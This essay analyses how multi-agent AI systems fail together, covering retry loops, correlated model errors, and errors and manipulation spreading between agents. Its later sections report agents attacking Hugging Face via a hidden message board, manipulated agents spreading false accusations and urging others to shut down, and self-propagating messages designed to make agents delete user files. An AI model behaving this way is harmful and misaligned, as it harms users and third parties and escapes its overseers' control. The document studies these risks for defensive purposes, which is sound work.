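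Some repairs made the loops stronger. After an outage in 2013, Spotify's engineers added detailed logging to failed requests to understand the retries. In a later outage, the logging made each retry take more work, which added load and caused more retries. When Amazon's SimpleDB database failed in 2014, storage servers retried an overloaded locking service several times and then took themselves out of use. Engineers decided that in future the servers should keep retrying. Huang and colleagues warn that unlimited retries can make the loop more severe. About a year later, persistent retries by storage servers kept an outage of another Amazon database, DynamoDB, going.

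Brooker explains why an organization might drift in this direction even without an outage to react to. Adding retries lowers the error rate engineers see day to day but makes a small outage more likely to become a large one. He also thinks the 2021 paper overstates how new its idea is, since people in control engineering, health care and other fields already knew such problems well.

### May's stability condition

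A retry loop can form between just a server and its clients. The theoretical ecologist Robert May asked what happens as the number of interacting parts grows. His paper *Will a Large Complex System be Stable?* (1972) built on Gardner and Ashby's computer studies of systems with 4, 7 and 10 variables, and gave a condition for stability in much larger systems.

May considered a system at equilibrium, in which every part is stable by itself: if something disturbs it slightly, it returns at a rate d. The condition uses these quantities:

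- n is the number of parts, which for May were species.
- C is the connectance, the probability that one part directly affects another.
- σ is the standard deviation of the strengths of those effects, which are random and average zero.

With time scaled so that d = 1, a large system of this kind is almost certainly stable when σ√(nC) is below 1 and almost certainly unstable when it is above 1. Each part receives about nC random pushes, some up and some down, which partly cancel, so their combined size grows with the square root of nC. Once that combined size exceeds the parts' own tendency to return, some small disturbance will grow instead of fading.

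With σ = 0.2 and C = 0.25, the expression is 0.2 × √(0.25n), or 0.1√n, which reaches 1 at n = 100. A random system of 50 such parts would very probably settle after a small disturbance, but one of 200 very probably would not, even though its parts are no worse.

Instability in May's sense differs from metastability. A vulnerable server withstands small disturbances and fails only after a large one, whereas a system beyond May's threshold moves away from equilibrium after even a tiny one. May's analysis holds only close to equilibrium, so it does not predict what happens to the system after that.

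May's condition rests on strong assumptions. *Spectral Methods in Complex Systems* (2025) lists them: every pair of parts has the same chance of interacting, every interaction strength comes from the same distribution with mean zero, and every part regulates itself equally. Real ecosystems do not meet these assumptions, and many do not behave as the condition suggests. *Complexity-stability relationships in competitive disordered dynamical systems* (2024) notes that rainforests, which have many strongly linked species, tend to be stable, while sparser arctic communities often fluctuate. *No complexity–stability relationship in empirical ecosystems* found no association between stability and the number of species, connectance or interaction strength across 116 food webs from around the world.

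One explanation is that food webs have a structure that random systems lack. A predator gains from its prey and the prey loses, so the two effects have opposite signs. Thorne (2026), in *Will a Large Complex System be Stable? Revisited*, recounts how Allesina and Tang added this to the condition, which becomes σ√(nC)(1 + ρ) < d, where ρ is the correlation between the two effects in a pair and is negative for predators and prey. With σ = 0.5 and C = 0.1, the limit is 40 species for random interactions but about 304 for predator-prey ones, according to *Stability Criteria for Complex Ecosystems* (2011). Structure can also reduce stability. The published version of that work, *Stability criteria for complex ecosystems*, found that mutually beneficial and competitive interactions are destabilizing, and that giving a predator-prey network a realistic food-web layout makes it less likely to be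 stable.

Soon after May's work, Roberts pointed out that it did not address whether the equilibrium could exist. *The feasibility of equilibria in large ecosystems* (2016) takes up this problem, since an ecosystem cannot have an equilibrium that requires a negative population of any species. The 2024 paper on competitive systems argues that even some random systems can become more stable as they get larger and their interactions get stronger.

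Defenders of May's result reply that more realistic assumptions change the numbers but don't remove the limit. *Higher-order interactions in random Lotka-Volterra communities* (2024) describes this as the main finding of the work that extended his condition. Thorne asks instead which structures let a system stay stable as it grows. In one of his tests, only an imbalance between the effects that two members of a pair have on each other can cause instability. If a predator gains exactly as much as its prey loses, their interaction can be very strong without destabilizing the system.

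*Component response rate variation underlies the stability of highly complex finite systems* treats May's condition as relevant to many kinds of networks, including banks. But the condition is a poor guide to how many servers or AI agents a system can safely hold, because engineers do not connect programs at random, and retries all push in the same direction, so their effects do not average to zero. May's result is better read as a proof that a system can be unstable even when every part is stable. The number 100 applies only to the example.

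### The Flash Crash

Financial markets connect programs that different firms wrote for different purposes. On May 6, 2010, US share prices collapsed and largely recovered in about 36 minutes. The staffs of the federal futures and securities regulators, the CFTC and the SEC, published their findings that September.

Investors were already nervous that day because of the European debt crisis. At 2:32 p.m. Eastern time, a mutual fund company began selling 75,000 E-mini contracts, worth about $4.1 billion, to protect its shareholdings. An E-mini is a futures contract on the S&P 500 share index. The company used a program that aimed to sell 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of the price or how quickly the sale went.

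High-frequency traders, whose programs trade very quickly and rarely hold anything for long, were among the first buyers. Other traders bought E-minis and sold the underlying shares, which spread the selling pressure to the stock market. By 2:45:28 the E-mini had fallen 5.1%, and offers to buy had shrunk to less than 1% of their level that morning. An automatic safeguard at the exchange then stopped E-mini trading for five seconds. When trading resumed, the price steadied and began to rise.

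Individual shares took longer to recover. More than 20,000 trades in over 300 securities took place at prices at least 60% above or below those of a few minutes earlier, some at a penny or less and some at $100,000. By 3:08 most prices were close to normal, and the main indices ended the day about 3% down.

The selling program's volume target could have been part of a feedback loop. In *The Flash Crash* (2010, revised 2014), Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues argue that volatile prices make high-frequency traders act faster, which raises trading volume. Higher volume would have allowed the program to sell more, which would have moved prices again. Volume per minute during the crash was nearly eight times its level earlier in the day.

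The seller, Waddell & Reed, denied that it had caused the fall. In a statement carried by FOW's *Regulators focus on S&P 500 futures in 'flash crash' probe*, it said its trades were about 1% of the day's volume and that the E-mini had risen during part of its sale. The timing of the sale gives the second point some support. The program had sold only about 35,000 contracts by 2:45, so if it sold all 75,000, as the firm said, more than half of the sale came after the price had hit its low. The share of daily volume is less persuasive, because how much the market could absorb depended on the buyers present in those few minutes. High-frequency traders and other short-term intermediaries never held more than 6,000 contracts between them.

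The role of high-frequency traders is also in dispute. In the 2014 version of their study, Kirilenko and colleagues concluded that these traders did not cause the crash but made it worse by taking the last available offers to buy before slower traders could. The later version in the *Journal of Finance* emphasizes that high-frequency traders did not change their trading pattern when prices fell, while slower market makers did. These findings are compatible, because a trading pattern that does little harm in a calm market can do more when buyers are scarce. The study does not independently confirm the official account, because regulators based part of that account on the study's early results.

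Researchers have disagreed even about the seller's orders. The data company Nanex argued that the program never submitted orders that would trade immediately, while Menkveld and Yueshen found that half of its orders would. They also suggested that the usual link between the prices of E-minis and a matching share fund broke down. CFTC commissioner Chilton (2010) concluded in *Crash Cart* that "there was no one culprit."

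The Flash Crash is a good example of an interaction failure because the selling program followed its instructions and the fast traders behaved as they usually did. It is a less certain example of a metastable failure, since the trigger was still present when prices reached their lowest point and nobody can tell whether the fall would have continued without it. But the recovery after a five-second pause suggests that the speed of the traders' reactions was part of the problem.

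### AI agents and a job queue

The retry calculation depends on a limit set by an engineer, such as three retries, but AI agents can decide for themselves how often to try again. In an experiment described in Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026), agents managed job queues for a system with finite bandwidth. When they had no other way to coordinate, they set up background programs that requested a place 30 times a second. In one run, the system accepted 117 of 2.4 million job requests, or about one in 20,500.

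An agent that cannot get a job through has a reason to ask more often, which leaves less room for other agents' requests. That would be a loop like the retry storm, with no fixed limit on how much the agents can multiply the load. It is less clear whether this happened. Anthropic does not report how many jobs the system could have accepted, so the 117 jobs might have been all it had room for. If so, the agents wasted requests but lost no work. Anthropic also does not report a trigger that went away while the overload continued, which a metastable failure would require. Researchers could test for such a failure by slowing the agents' requests for a minute and then letting them choose their own rate again.

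Anthropic suggests giving agents a shared forum where they can agree on rules, but says its success would depend on the agents' instructions, their motivations and how inclined the underlying model is to cooperate. A limit enforced by the queue would not depend on any of these, although agents would still have to share places in the queue fairly.

### Why tests at ordinary load miss the loop

In the retry example, a test at 600 requests a second would cause no failures and therefore no retries, so it would not reveal that retries can keep the server overloaded. A tester who kept raising the load until errors appeared would learn that the capacity is 1,000 requests a second, but not that recovery requires a load below 250. To discover that, the tester would have to overload the server, lower the load and see whether it recovers.

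Tests at unusually low load can miss even the fault that triggers a feedback loop. In July 2021, Microsoft engineers released faulty code for the Azure cloud service on the Friday before a long holiday weekend. The code used too much processing power, but the service had enough to spare while traffic was light. When customers returned after the weekend, requests timed out and retries added to the load.

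Testing at peak load is more revealing but riskier. Twitter regularly ran such tests on a core service that had been in use for years, and one of them set off a metastable failure. The cause was garbage collection, in which a program clears out memory it no longer needs. A longer queue of jobs left more memory to manage, which took processing time away from the jobs and made the queue even longer. Operators cut the load to more than 20% below an earlier level at which the service had been healthy, but the queue was still over 50% longer than it had been then. The service recovered only when they restarted it.

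Testing a system with a deliberate shock can give false reassurance if the shock is slightly too small. In the MongoDB experiment, Huang and colleagues cut the main server's processing power by 78% for 10 seconds, and the database recovered. An 80% cut for 10 seconds left it stuck in the failure even after the power was restored. It recovered from an 80% cut that lasted 9 seconds, and from one that lasted 10 seconds when the ordinary load was about 30% lower. *Analyzing Metastable Failures* (Isaacs, Alvaro and colleagues, 2025) proposes using models to narrow down which combinations of size, duration and load to test.

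## Identical agents that make the same mistake together

Retries overload a server because many clients follow the same rule at the same time. AI agents that run on the same model can also act alike, even if they never exchange a message. This matters most when people add agents so that one can catch another's mistakes.

### Why copies act alike

According to Anthropic, agents differ only in their model, their scaffolding (the software that runs the model and gives it tools) and their context (the text the model is working from). Copies of one model that start with the same instructions therefore differ only by chance. A language model gives each possible next word a probability and usually picks one at random, so two copies can answer differently. But when one option is much more probable than the rest, most copies will choose it.

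In an experiment that Anthropic reported in August 2026, 30 agents on the same model began building a game at the same moment, and 18 chose the same name, "mvp-game-loop," for a branch, which is a separate line of work on shared code. In another experiment, each agent in a group had to create something impressive, and over half built either a ray tracer, which draws images by simulating light, or a compiler that can compile itself. Agents with similar projects ran into similar failures even though they could communicate. In several runs of a writing workshop with no guidance on subject, agents titled their first story "The Cartographer's Last Commission."

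Anthropic also had agents play a repeated prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player gains by betraying the others but all do better if everyone cooperates. The agents settled on the same strategy and all betrayed each other at the same time, which ruined their rewards. This is weaker evidence that the agents were inherently similar, because they could talk to each other, and discussion can also produce conformity.

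Anthropic expects deployed agents to vary more than this, since they will have different contexts and presumably won't all be Claude models. It still expects them to behave more alike than people would in the same situation. None of these experiments had a human comparison group, though, and 30 human programmers starting the same game might also favor an obvious name.

A larger study has the same weakness. For *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) drew 50 answers from each model to each of 100 open-ended requests, with settings that allowed plenty of randomness. In 79% of cases, a model's answers to one request had an average similarity in meaning above 0.8. Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, object that answers to the same request resemble one another anyway. Even pairs that expressed different ideas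 scored above 0.8 between 20% and 32% of the time. Jiang's pairs did so two to three times as often, so the objection accounts for only part of the similarity, but without human answers for comparison nobody can say whether the rest is unusual.

Schaeffer and colleagues collected 750 metaphors for time from 15 newer models by Google, Anthropic and OpenAI, and 80.5% of the metaphors used a river. Time was one of the least varied of their twelve topics, and changing the prompt reliably made answers more varied.

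### The beta-factor model

When several parts fail together because they share a weakness or a circumstance, engineers call it a common-cause failure. *Common Cause Failures (CCFs)*, a set of teaching slides by Rausand and Lundteigen, divides the shared cause into a root cause, such as a maintenance error, and a coupling factor, which exposes several parts to it. Typical coupling factors are shared design, software, procedures or location. A common-cause failure differs from a cascade, in which one part fails because another did.

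The most widely used model of these failures is the beta-factor model, which K. N. Fleming introduced in 1975. Beta (β) is the share of a part's failures that are common-cause. The model assumes that such a failure disables every redundant part at once. If each of n parts fails with probability q, the probability that all of them fail is approximately:

βq + ((1 − β)q)ⁿ

Suppose each of three parts fails with probability 0.01. If they fail independently (β = 0), the probability that all three fail is 0.01³, or one in a million. If a tenth of failures are shared by all three (β = 0.1), that probability is at least 0.1 × 0.01, or one in a thousand.

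| Redundant parts | All fail, none shared | All fail, a tenth shared | All fail, half shared |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 100 | 1 in 100 | 1 in 100 |
| 2 | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 925 | 1 in 199 |
| 3 | 1 in 1,000,000 | 1 in 999 | 1 in 200 |
| 10 | 1 in 10²⁰ | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 200 |

When a tenth of failures are shared, a second part is still worth adding, but the third through tenth add almost no reliability. Majority voting doesn't solve this because, as Rausand and Lundteigen point out, the common-cause term is the same under any voting rule.

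A checklist in IEC 61508, a standard for industrial safety equipment, gives values of β between 0.5% and 10%. When failures are rare, β is close to the correlation between two parts' errors, which is 0 if they fail independently and 1 if they always fail together. This allows a comparison with language models. Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, found a correlation of 0.80 between the errors in repeated answers from a single model. The comparison is rough because models make far more errors on a hard benchmark than safety valves do in service, but the gap is large.

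### Models from different developers

Different models also tend to make the same mistakes, so using a mix of models may not prevent shared failures. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared pairs of models using multiple-choice answers from two public leaderboards, one covering 71 models and the other 349. When both models in a pair got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on the smaller leaderboard and 42% on the larger. Random choice among the wrong answers would give 33% and 13%, respectively. Sharing a developer raised agreement by about 2 percentage points on the smaller leaderboard and 7 on the larger. More accurate models shared more of their errors, even when they came from different developers.

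Two models can share more errors than random choice would predict simply because some wrong answers are more plausible than others. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (Tieman and Markou, 2026) accounted for this by using other models' errors to estimate how plausible each question's wrong answers were. Across 38 models and ten benchmarks, pairs of models still shared more errors than this would explain. The excess was 48% smaller for pairs whose writing differed most in its sequential patterns, as measured with a compression program, than for the most similar pairs. It barely changed with how much two models' answers differed in meaning, so a group of models can seem varied and still make the same mistakes.

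Shared errors are a particular problem when models check other models' work. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, asked models to pick the better of two responses. GPT-5.6-sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 were 91% to 93% accurate on 400 pairs, but they erred together 7.7 times as often as independent judges would. The average correlation between their errors was 0.56. Hossain and colleagues calculate the equivalent number of independent judges as n/(1 + (n − 1)ρ), where n is the number of judges and ρ is the average correlation. By this formula, the three models are equivalent to about 1.4 independent judges.

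Using a different company's model did not help in this test. Across six leading models, the average correlation was 0.42 between companies and 0.40 among three Gemini models from Google. Pairing a leading model with a small open-weight model (one anyone can download) lowered the correlation to 0.07, but the small models were also much less accurate. A vote among the original three was right 93.3% of the time, compared with 91.5% for a mixed group of eleven.

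Some of the shared error may come from mistakes in the benchmark's answer key. When the key is wrong, every judge that picked the better response is marked wrong, and such cases make up a larger share of an accurate judge's errors. Hossain and colleagues found that changing up to 10% of the labels at random barely affected the correlation among ten weaker judges, but this may not hold for judges that are rarely wrong.

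Chen's study suggests that using models from different developers helps a little. The correlation was 0.53 within a developer's family of models and 0.46 across families on a mix of benchmarks, and the gap was smaller on a harder one. Combining models of similar accuracy beat repeated answers from the best one by about 2.7 percentage points. When accuracy was unequal, voting usually did worse than the best member, because weaker models outvoted it. For example, in *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a vote among 15 models was right 84.3% of the time and the best single model 90.5%, although for 98.4% of the questions at least one model had the right answer.

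Correlations between pairs can also understate the risk to the whole group. Chen gave 330 mathematics problems to 67 models from 21 developers, and all the models failed on the same 17 problems, or 5.2%. Estimates based on the pairwise correlations put that share at only 2.1% to 2.3%. Those 17 problems fit the beta-factor model's assumption that a shared cause disables every part, though that assumption may look too pessimistic.

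People also make the same mistakes as each other, but probably less often. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports an average error correlation of 0.77 among GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 forecasting questions, and cites 0.1 to 0.3 as typical for human forecasters. The comparison is only a rough guide, because the human range comes from earlier research and GPT-4o is an old model.

### Programs that fail on the same inputs

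Software engineers tried to make program failures independent by having separate teams write programs to the same specification. In this method, called N-version programming, the system takes a majority vote of the programs' outputs. In 1986, John Knight and Nancy Leveson tested the method with 27 programmers who worked without communicating. Their programs failed on the same inputs far more often than they would have if the failures were independent.

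*N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) repeated the experiment with AI agents. It used five agent systems, 23 models and three programming languages, and 48 of the resulting programs passed the entry test. Over a million random inputs, two or more programs failed on the same input 429 times, compared with about 115 times expected if the failures were independent. Many of the programs made the same geometrical mistake of calculating the circle that passes through three points instead of the smallest circle that contains them, which is sometimes smaller.

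Voting still helped, reducing the average number of failures from 387 for a single program to 131 for a group of three. Ron and colleagues consider this strong evidence for the method. But one program failed 10,469 times, and without it the average for a single program would have been about 173. Much of the gain therefore came from outvoting that program. The worst group of three still failed on 419 inputs, because a majority vote cannot correct a mistake that two of the three programs share.

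In *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026) tested voting among programs that twelve models wrote for 224 problems in five languages. Voting among three programs from different models achieved 44% of the improvement that would have been possible if their failures were independent. When all three programs came from the same model, it achieved only 27%. Asking for unconventional solutions or step-by-step reasoning hardly helped, so a prompt that makes answers more varied doesn't necessarily make their errors more independent. Failures also overlapped more on edge cases, such as the largest allowed input, where a backup would be most useful.

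### When many agents turn at once

A shared mistake is more serious if it is harmful behavior rather than a wrong answer. Anderson is concerned with a model that behaves well in most contexts and badly in a few, whereas many accounts of AI risk involve a model that secretly pursues the same bad goal everywhere. Agents at an AI company may all work in one codebase or read the same popular website. If something there, such as a planted trigger or a persuasive idea, makes one agent misbehave, it could do the same to every copy that reads it. Anderson calls the result a "sudden turn." The agents would not have to plan it, so evidence that a model has no consistent hidden goals would not rule it out.

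In Anderson's main example, a group of OpenAI agents attacked the company Hugging Face during cybersecurity evaluations. The agents shared methods on a hidden message board, and at least one cited its peers' actions as a reason to continue. Anderson acknowledges that agents probably found the board only if they were already looking for ways to cheat, so the board may have encouraged bad behavior without causing it. OpenAI had also turned off its monitoring and used models that were less likely to refuse hacking requests. Outside investigations were still under way when Anderson wrote.

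The attack is also better evidence that behavior spreads between agents than that a shared environment can make them all misbehave at once. Anderson cites no incident or experiment showing the latter, and he notes that the correlation between agents' failures would depend on why they misbehave. He also cites a study by Papadopoulos and colleagues that found the spread of bad ideas between agents easy to prevent at present, though he suspects that realistic spread is hard to simulate. The measured correlations make simultaneous misbehavior plausible, but they come from mistakes on test questions, and responses to a harmful trigger could be correlated differently.

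Anderson recommends monitoring a group of agents with a model from a different family. This is sensible because a copy of the agents' model would be exposed to the same trigger, but Hossain and Chen's results suggest that a model from another leading developer may be less independent than expected.

### A flaw multiplied

One could object that this is ordinary component failure on a larger scale, since a thousand copies of a flawed model all share its flaw. The isolation test supports this objection when the failure is just a wrong answer, because each copy would have made the mistake alone and correcting the model would correct them all.

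The size of the loss depends on how many agents share a flaw as well as on the flaw itself. Suppose a company uses 1,000 agents to pay invoices, and each has a one-in-1,000 chance of making a serious error on any given day. The company will average one error a day whether the agents fail independently or all together. If they fail independently, a day with more than ten errors will practically never happen. If they fail together, the company will usually have no errors, but about once every three years it will have 1,000 in a day. Staff who can correct ten errors a day could handle the independent failures but not 1,000 errors at once. Testing one agent would not show which case applies, because its error rate is the same in both.

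If every error causes the same loss and nobody relies on one agent to back up another, the average loss is also the same, and the objection holds. It fails when losses grow faster than the number of errors, as they do once the staff can't keep up with the errors.

Identical agents can also fail together when none of them has a flaw. For example, "mvp-game-loop" is a good branch name for an agent working alone, and it becomes a problem only when 17 other agents choose it for the same code.

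## How errors and false agreement spread from agent to agent

Copies of one model can make the same mistake without communicating. When agents read one another's work, a mistake can also spread to agents that would not have made it themselves.

Suppose an agent at the online shop misreads a supplier's email and writes in the shared notes that a delivery will arrive on Friday, when the email said Monday. Another agent reads the notes and promises customers a Friday delivery. A third agent, checking the date, finds Friday in both the notes and the promise and reports that two sources confirm it, although only one agent opened the email. The misreading is a component failure, but the false confirmation comes from the way the agents used one another's work.

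Agreement is strong evidence only when the sources are independent. Suppose Friday and Monday are equally likely beforehand, and an agent that reads the email gets the day right 80% of the time. If four agents read it, make independent errors and all answer Friday, the chance they are right is 0.8⁴/(0.8⁴ + 0.2⁴), or 99.6%. If one agent read it and the other three repeated its answer, the chance is still 80%. The four messages could look identical in both cases, so a later agent can't know how much to trust them unless each message includes the source of its answer.

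### How far an error travels

A branching calculation, like those epidemiologists use for infections, can roughly estimate how many agents will repeat an error. Suppose k agents read each message, and a share a of them accept an error in it and repeat it. Each agent that repeats the error then leads R = ka others to do so, on average. The error spreads from the first agent to an expected R agents, then R², then R³, so the expected total, including the first agent, is 1 + R + R² + ..., which equals 1/(1 − R) if R is below 1.

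With four readers for each message, the results are:

| Share that accepts the error (a) | R | Expected total affected | Chance that no reader accepts the original error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 0.40 | 1.7 | 66% |
| 0.20 | 0.80 | 5 | 41% |
| 0.24 | 0.96 | 25 | 33% |
| 0.25 | 1.00 | No limit | 32% |

Raising a from 0.20 to 0.24 multiplies the expected total by five. A tester who showed a false message to 100 agents and saw 20 accept it could not tell those two values apart, because the 95% confidence interval runs from about 12% to 28%. Over that range, the expected total goes from about two agents to no limit. A tester can therefore measure fairly carefully how easily each agent accepts errors and still learn very little about how far an error will spread.

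Experience can mislead people in the same way. When a is 0.24, a third of errors stop with the agent that made them, even though the average error reaches 25 agents. A team could see several errors disappear harmlessly before one spreads widely.

The calculation assumes an endless supply of new readers, whereas in a team of six the same agents soon meet the error again. It also assumes that nobody checks the original source or issues a correction, and that the error never changes as agents reword it. Finally, it treats a, the chance that an agent accepts the error, as constant, but an agent may accept a claim more readily after hearing it from three others than after hearing it once. If so, an error that would normally die out could keep spreading after a few agents happened to agree on it.

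The average can also be misleading if the readers are copies of one model. An a of 0.20 could mean that every copy accepts the same one in five errors and rejects the rest. R would then be 4 for the accepted errors, although someone using the average would expect errors to die out.

### When to trust a lone dissenter

Anthropic tested how agents weigh one another's reports in two experiments published in August 2026. In one, an agent made 10 to 15 decisions, such as which route to take, about a world it could not see. It relied on reports from four scripted scouts, one of which lied at a fixed rate about things that mattered to the decision. The scouts' reports partly overlapped, so a lie would eventually contradict an honest report, but nobody told the agent that any scout might be unreliable.

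Anthropic compared the agents with two simple policies. One averaged all the scouts' reports, and the other ignored the lying scout once two others had contradicted it. Newer models generally came closer to the second policy. As the scout lied more often, the route-choice accuracy of Anthropic's Sonnet models fell to 0.62, while that of Mythos 5 stayed near 0.85.

The other experiment used a "hidden profile," a task that psychologists designed for human groups. Four agents had to choose between two options, such as two candidates for a job. The facts they all knew favored the worse option, while facts that only individual agents knew should have tipped the decision to the better one. The agents discussed the choice and then voted. Across 400 episodes per model, the better option won a majority in about 85% of episodes with Mythos 5 but only 17% to 36% with the other models. Four agents voting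 at random would give the better option at least three votes 31% of the time, so most of these groups did about as well as chance or worse.

Anthropic also gave a single agent all the facts, and it chose correctly nearly every time. This result makes the experiment good evidence of an interaction failure. The models could reason from the facts when they had them all, so the groups' lower accuracy came from dividing the facts among agents and leaving them to agree. Human groups often fail in the same way, because people never mention what only they know or don't press it once a consensus has formed.

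Making agents more suspicious would help with the lying scout but make the hidden-profile task harder. Suppose three agents recommend buying a house and a fourth reports that the foundation is cracked. If all four inspected the foundation and the other three found it sound, the fourth is probably mistaken or lying. If only the fourth inspected it, the group should rely on its report, and an agent that always discounts a lone dissenter would buy the house anyway. An agent that always believes the dissenter would let one liar block any purchase.

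A better rule would depend on who was in a position to know. An agent following it would be suspicious of a report that others have contradicted, but would ask a follow-up question about one that nobody else could have checked. Anthropic points out that human institutions make similar distinctions, as when courts discount testimony from people with an interest in the case but protect a lone witness. Anthropic also found that every model understood in the abstract that consensus is not necessarily evidence, but that the models didn't tend to act on this without prompting.

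### Majorities, authorities and hand-offs

The experiments by Huang and colleagues on agents with fixed roles also included several tests of false agreement. In one, a team judged a news story that was false but popular. Seven agents relied on well-known outlets with many views and likes, which carried the story, and three checked specialist sources, which contradicted it. A summarizing agent read all their judgments over five rounds and gave a verdict. Nobody told it to follow the majority, but in 6 of 10 runs its final verdict was that the story was true.

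The majority may not have caused agents to believe the story. The seven agents also cited more popular and better-known sources, and the experiment never tested a smaller group citing those sources. It also never gave all the evidence to a single agent, which might have believed the story too.

A second test varied which side had the majority. A new smartphone was overheating, and a moderator had to choose between slowing its processor and repairing the software. Analysts favored slowing the processor after reading customer reviews, while engineers correctly favored the repair after running diagnostics. In two conditions, Huang and colleagues had the moderator's instructions lean toward the minority's choice. With seven engineers and three analysts, the moderator had switched to the repair by the end of three runs out of four. With seven analysts and three engineers, it switched to slowing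 the processor in all four.

Huang and colleagues treat both results as majority bias, but the moderator was right to switch when the engineers were in the majority, so only the four runs with seven analysts show harm. Following a majority is sensible when its members have independent evidence. Here the analysts all relied on customer reviews, about 80% of which mentioned heat or battery life, so agreement among seven analysts was little more evidence than the opinion of one.

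Describing one agent as an authority had a larger effect. Five agents in sequence prepared a treatment plan for a patient. One applied clinical guidelines and reached the correct plan. The next played a senior clinician with strong biases and recommended a wrong one. An auditor then checked for allergies, dangerous drug combinations and incorrect doses, and a summarizer issued the final plan. The auditor and summarizer chose the correct plan in all 10 runs when their instructions did not describe the clinician as an authority, but the wrong plan in all 10 runs when the instructions described the clinician as highly experienced, even though those instructions included a reminder that authorities can be wrong.

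The difference between 0 and 10 errors is large, but ten runs with identical clinical inputs don't show how often this would happen with other patients. The auditor was also a weak safeguard because its instructions limited it to procedural checks. Still, the experiment shows that a correct answer already in the record may not help if later agents have a reason to prefer an answer from another source.

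Errors can also build up without any disagreement. In another experiment, an engineer agent interpreted a technical report on a product, a designer turned the interpretation into an advertisement, and a product manager polished it. Only the engineer saw the original report. GPT-5 compared the final advertisement with the report and scored it from 1 (completely accurate) to 10 (fabricated). A score of 4 to 6 meant the advertisement left out an important limit, such as describing a watch as ready for the beach when it was waterproof only in a pool. Across five products, with three runs each, the average scores ranged from 5.67 to 7.33.

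Most of the changes were subtle. Of 61 that Huang and colleagues classified, 32 were omissions, 24 were exaggerations, and only 2 were fabrications. An omission is hard for the next agent to catch because nothing in the text looks wrong. Small losses also compound, so if each of three agents in a chain kept 90% of a report's caveats, only 73% would remain.

It is less certain that the hand-offs caused the drift. Advertisements normally exaggerate and leave out limitations, so one agent writing directly from the report might have scored just as badly. Huang and colleagues did not test this. They also scored only the final text, so the results can't show whether the drift grew at each step.

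### Six agents on a shared server

Experiments with fixed scripts don't show what agents do when they have more freedom. In *Agents of Chaos*, Shapira, Wendler and colleagues (2026) ran six agents for two weeks with their own email accounts, lasting memory and almost unrestricted control of their virtual machines. Four used the model Kimi K2.5 and two used Claude Opus 4.6. The agents talked to people and to one another on Discord, a chat service, while twenty researchers tried to make them misbehave. One example is enough to prove a vulnerability, so the study was designed to find out which failures were possible rather than to measure how often they happened.

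Three of the eleven main cases involved harm that passed, or could have passed, between agents:

- A researcher told two agents, Ash and Flux, to reply to each other's messages with a thought and a further question. They kept this up for at least nine days and used about 60,000 tokens, the word fragments in which models read and write. That is roughly the length of a short novel, so the cost was small, but nothing in the instructions would have ended the conversation. Flux also set up a background program to check for new messages indefinitely.
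- Another researcher persuaded Ash to help write a "constitution" for the chat server and to keep a link to it in its memory. The researcher could still edit the document and added holidays with special rules. On one of them, Ash tried to persuade other agents to shut down. It also gave another agent the link without being told to.
- A researcher posing as Ash's owner claimed that a named person was a violent threat and told Ash to spread the warning. Ash emailed its whole contact list. It also tried to post the claim on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, but its account was temporarily suspended.

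All three cases began with a person giving instructions, and in the last two Ash would have been vulnerable without any other agent present. Contact between agents mattered because it gave the manipulation a way to spread. How far it spread is less clear, since the known recipients of the false accusation were mostly researchers, and Shapira and colleagues do not report that the other agent obeyed the constitution.

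The same contact also helped agents protect and teach one another. A researcher asked the two Claude agents, Doug and Mira, to move a file. Doug refused, but Mira agreed. When they later posted summaries of their work, Doug recognized the request and warned Mira that the researcher was probing their systems. Mira decided to stop complying with such requests. Doug had also taught Mira how to download research papers, and the two worked out why Doug's method failed on Mira's machine.

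In another test, a researcher tried to get an agent to broadcast a fake system update with hidden instructions for other agents. The agent decoded the instructions, recognized them as an attempt to steal data and refused. It also rejected versions that put the instructions in an image or added official-looking tags.

In one case, two agents, Doug and Mira, reached the right answer through a flawed check. A researcher posing as their owner emailed them to say that an impostor had taken over the owner's accounts. Both agents rejected the claim, and Mira praised Doug's matching answer as "good redundancy." But they had checked the story by asking the owner's Discord account, which an impostor would have controlled if the story had been true. Because both relied on the same check, their agreement added almost no evidence that they were right. A test that scored only their answers would have missed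 this problem.

### Messages that tell agents to pass them on

Some messages could spread because they instruct agents to pass them on. In *Mind Viruses*, Papadopoulos, Shah and colleagues (2026) used a language model to write such messages and repeatedly improved the ones that spread best. In one setting, an agent carrying the message joined five others on a coding project. In another, agents met in pairs, and after each meeting they forgot the conversation but kept their files.

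The messages did spread. Some promoted a belief, such as the importance of whales or the supremacy of AI, and others called for an action, such as deleting a user's files. In tests of the messages that called for an action, agents carrying a message passed it on in about half of their meetings, so by the branching calculation it would keep spreading if each carrier met more than about two new agents. The success rate was 55% when the agent had saved the message in a file that became part of its instructions each time it started, and 17% when it had used an ordinary file.

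These rates are close to a worst case, because the researchers had refined the messages against models they knew to be susceptible and the agents could rewrite their own instructions. Claude Sonnet 4.6 refused to pass on any of the messages, but GPT-5.4 was about as susceptible as Claude Haiku 4.5. Agents with a task to do often lost track of the message. Harmful beliefs spread less well than harmless ones.

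Papadopoulos and colleagues added a short warning about self-spreading ideas to the agents' instructions. The warning stopped the messages almost completely, even after the researchers tried to refine them to get past it. Some warned agents persuaded carriers to delete the message. The usual method also failed to produce a message that could spread on a simulated social network. On Moltbook, the researchers found several attempts at self-spreading messages, but none was very successful. They conclude that the risk is real but currently limited.

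Messages also changed as they spread. One began by telling agents that they depended on American technology and ended up as a framework about the operating system they ran on. It kept spreading after it had lost most of its original meaning. Messages that told agents to copy them word for word stayed more intact. The branching calculation misses these changes because it only counts how many agents repeat a message.

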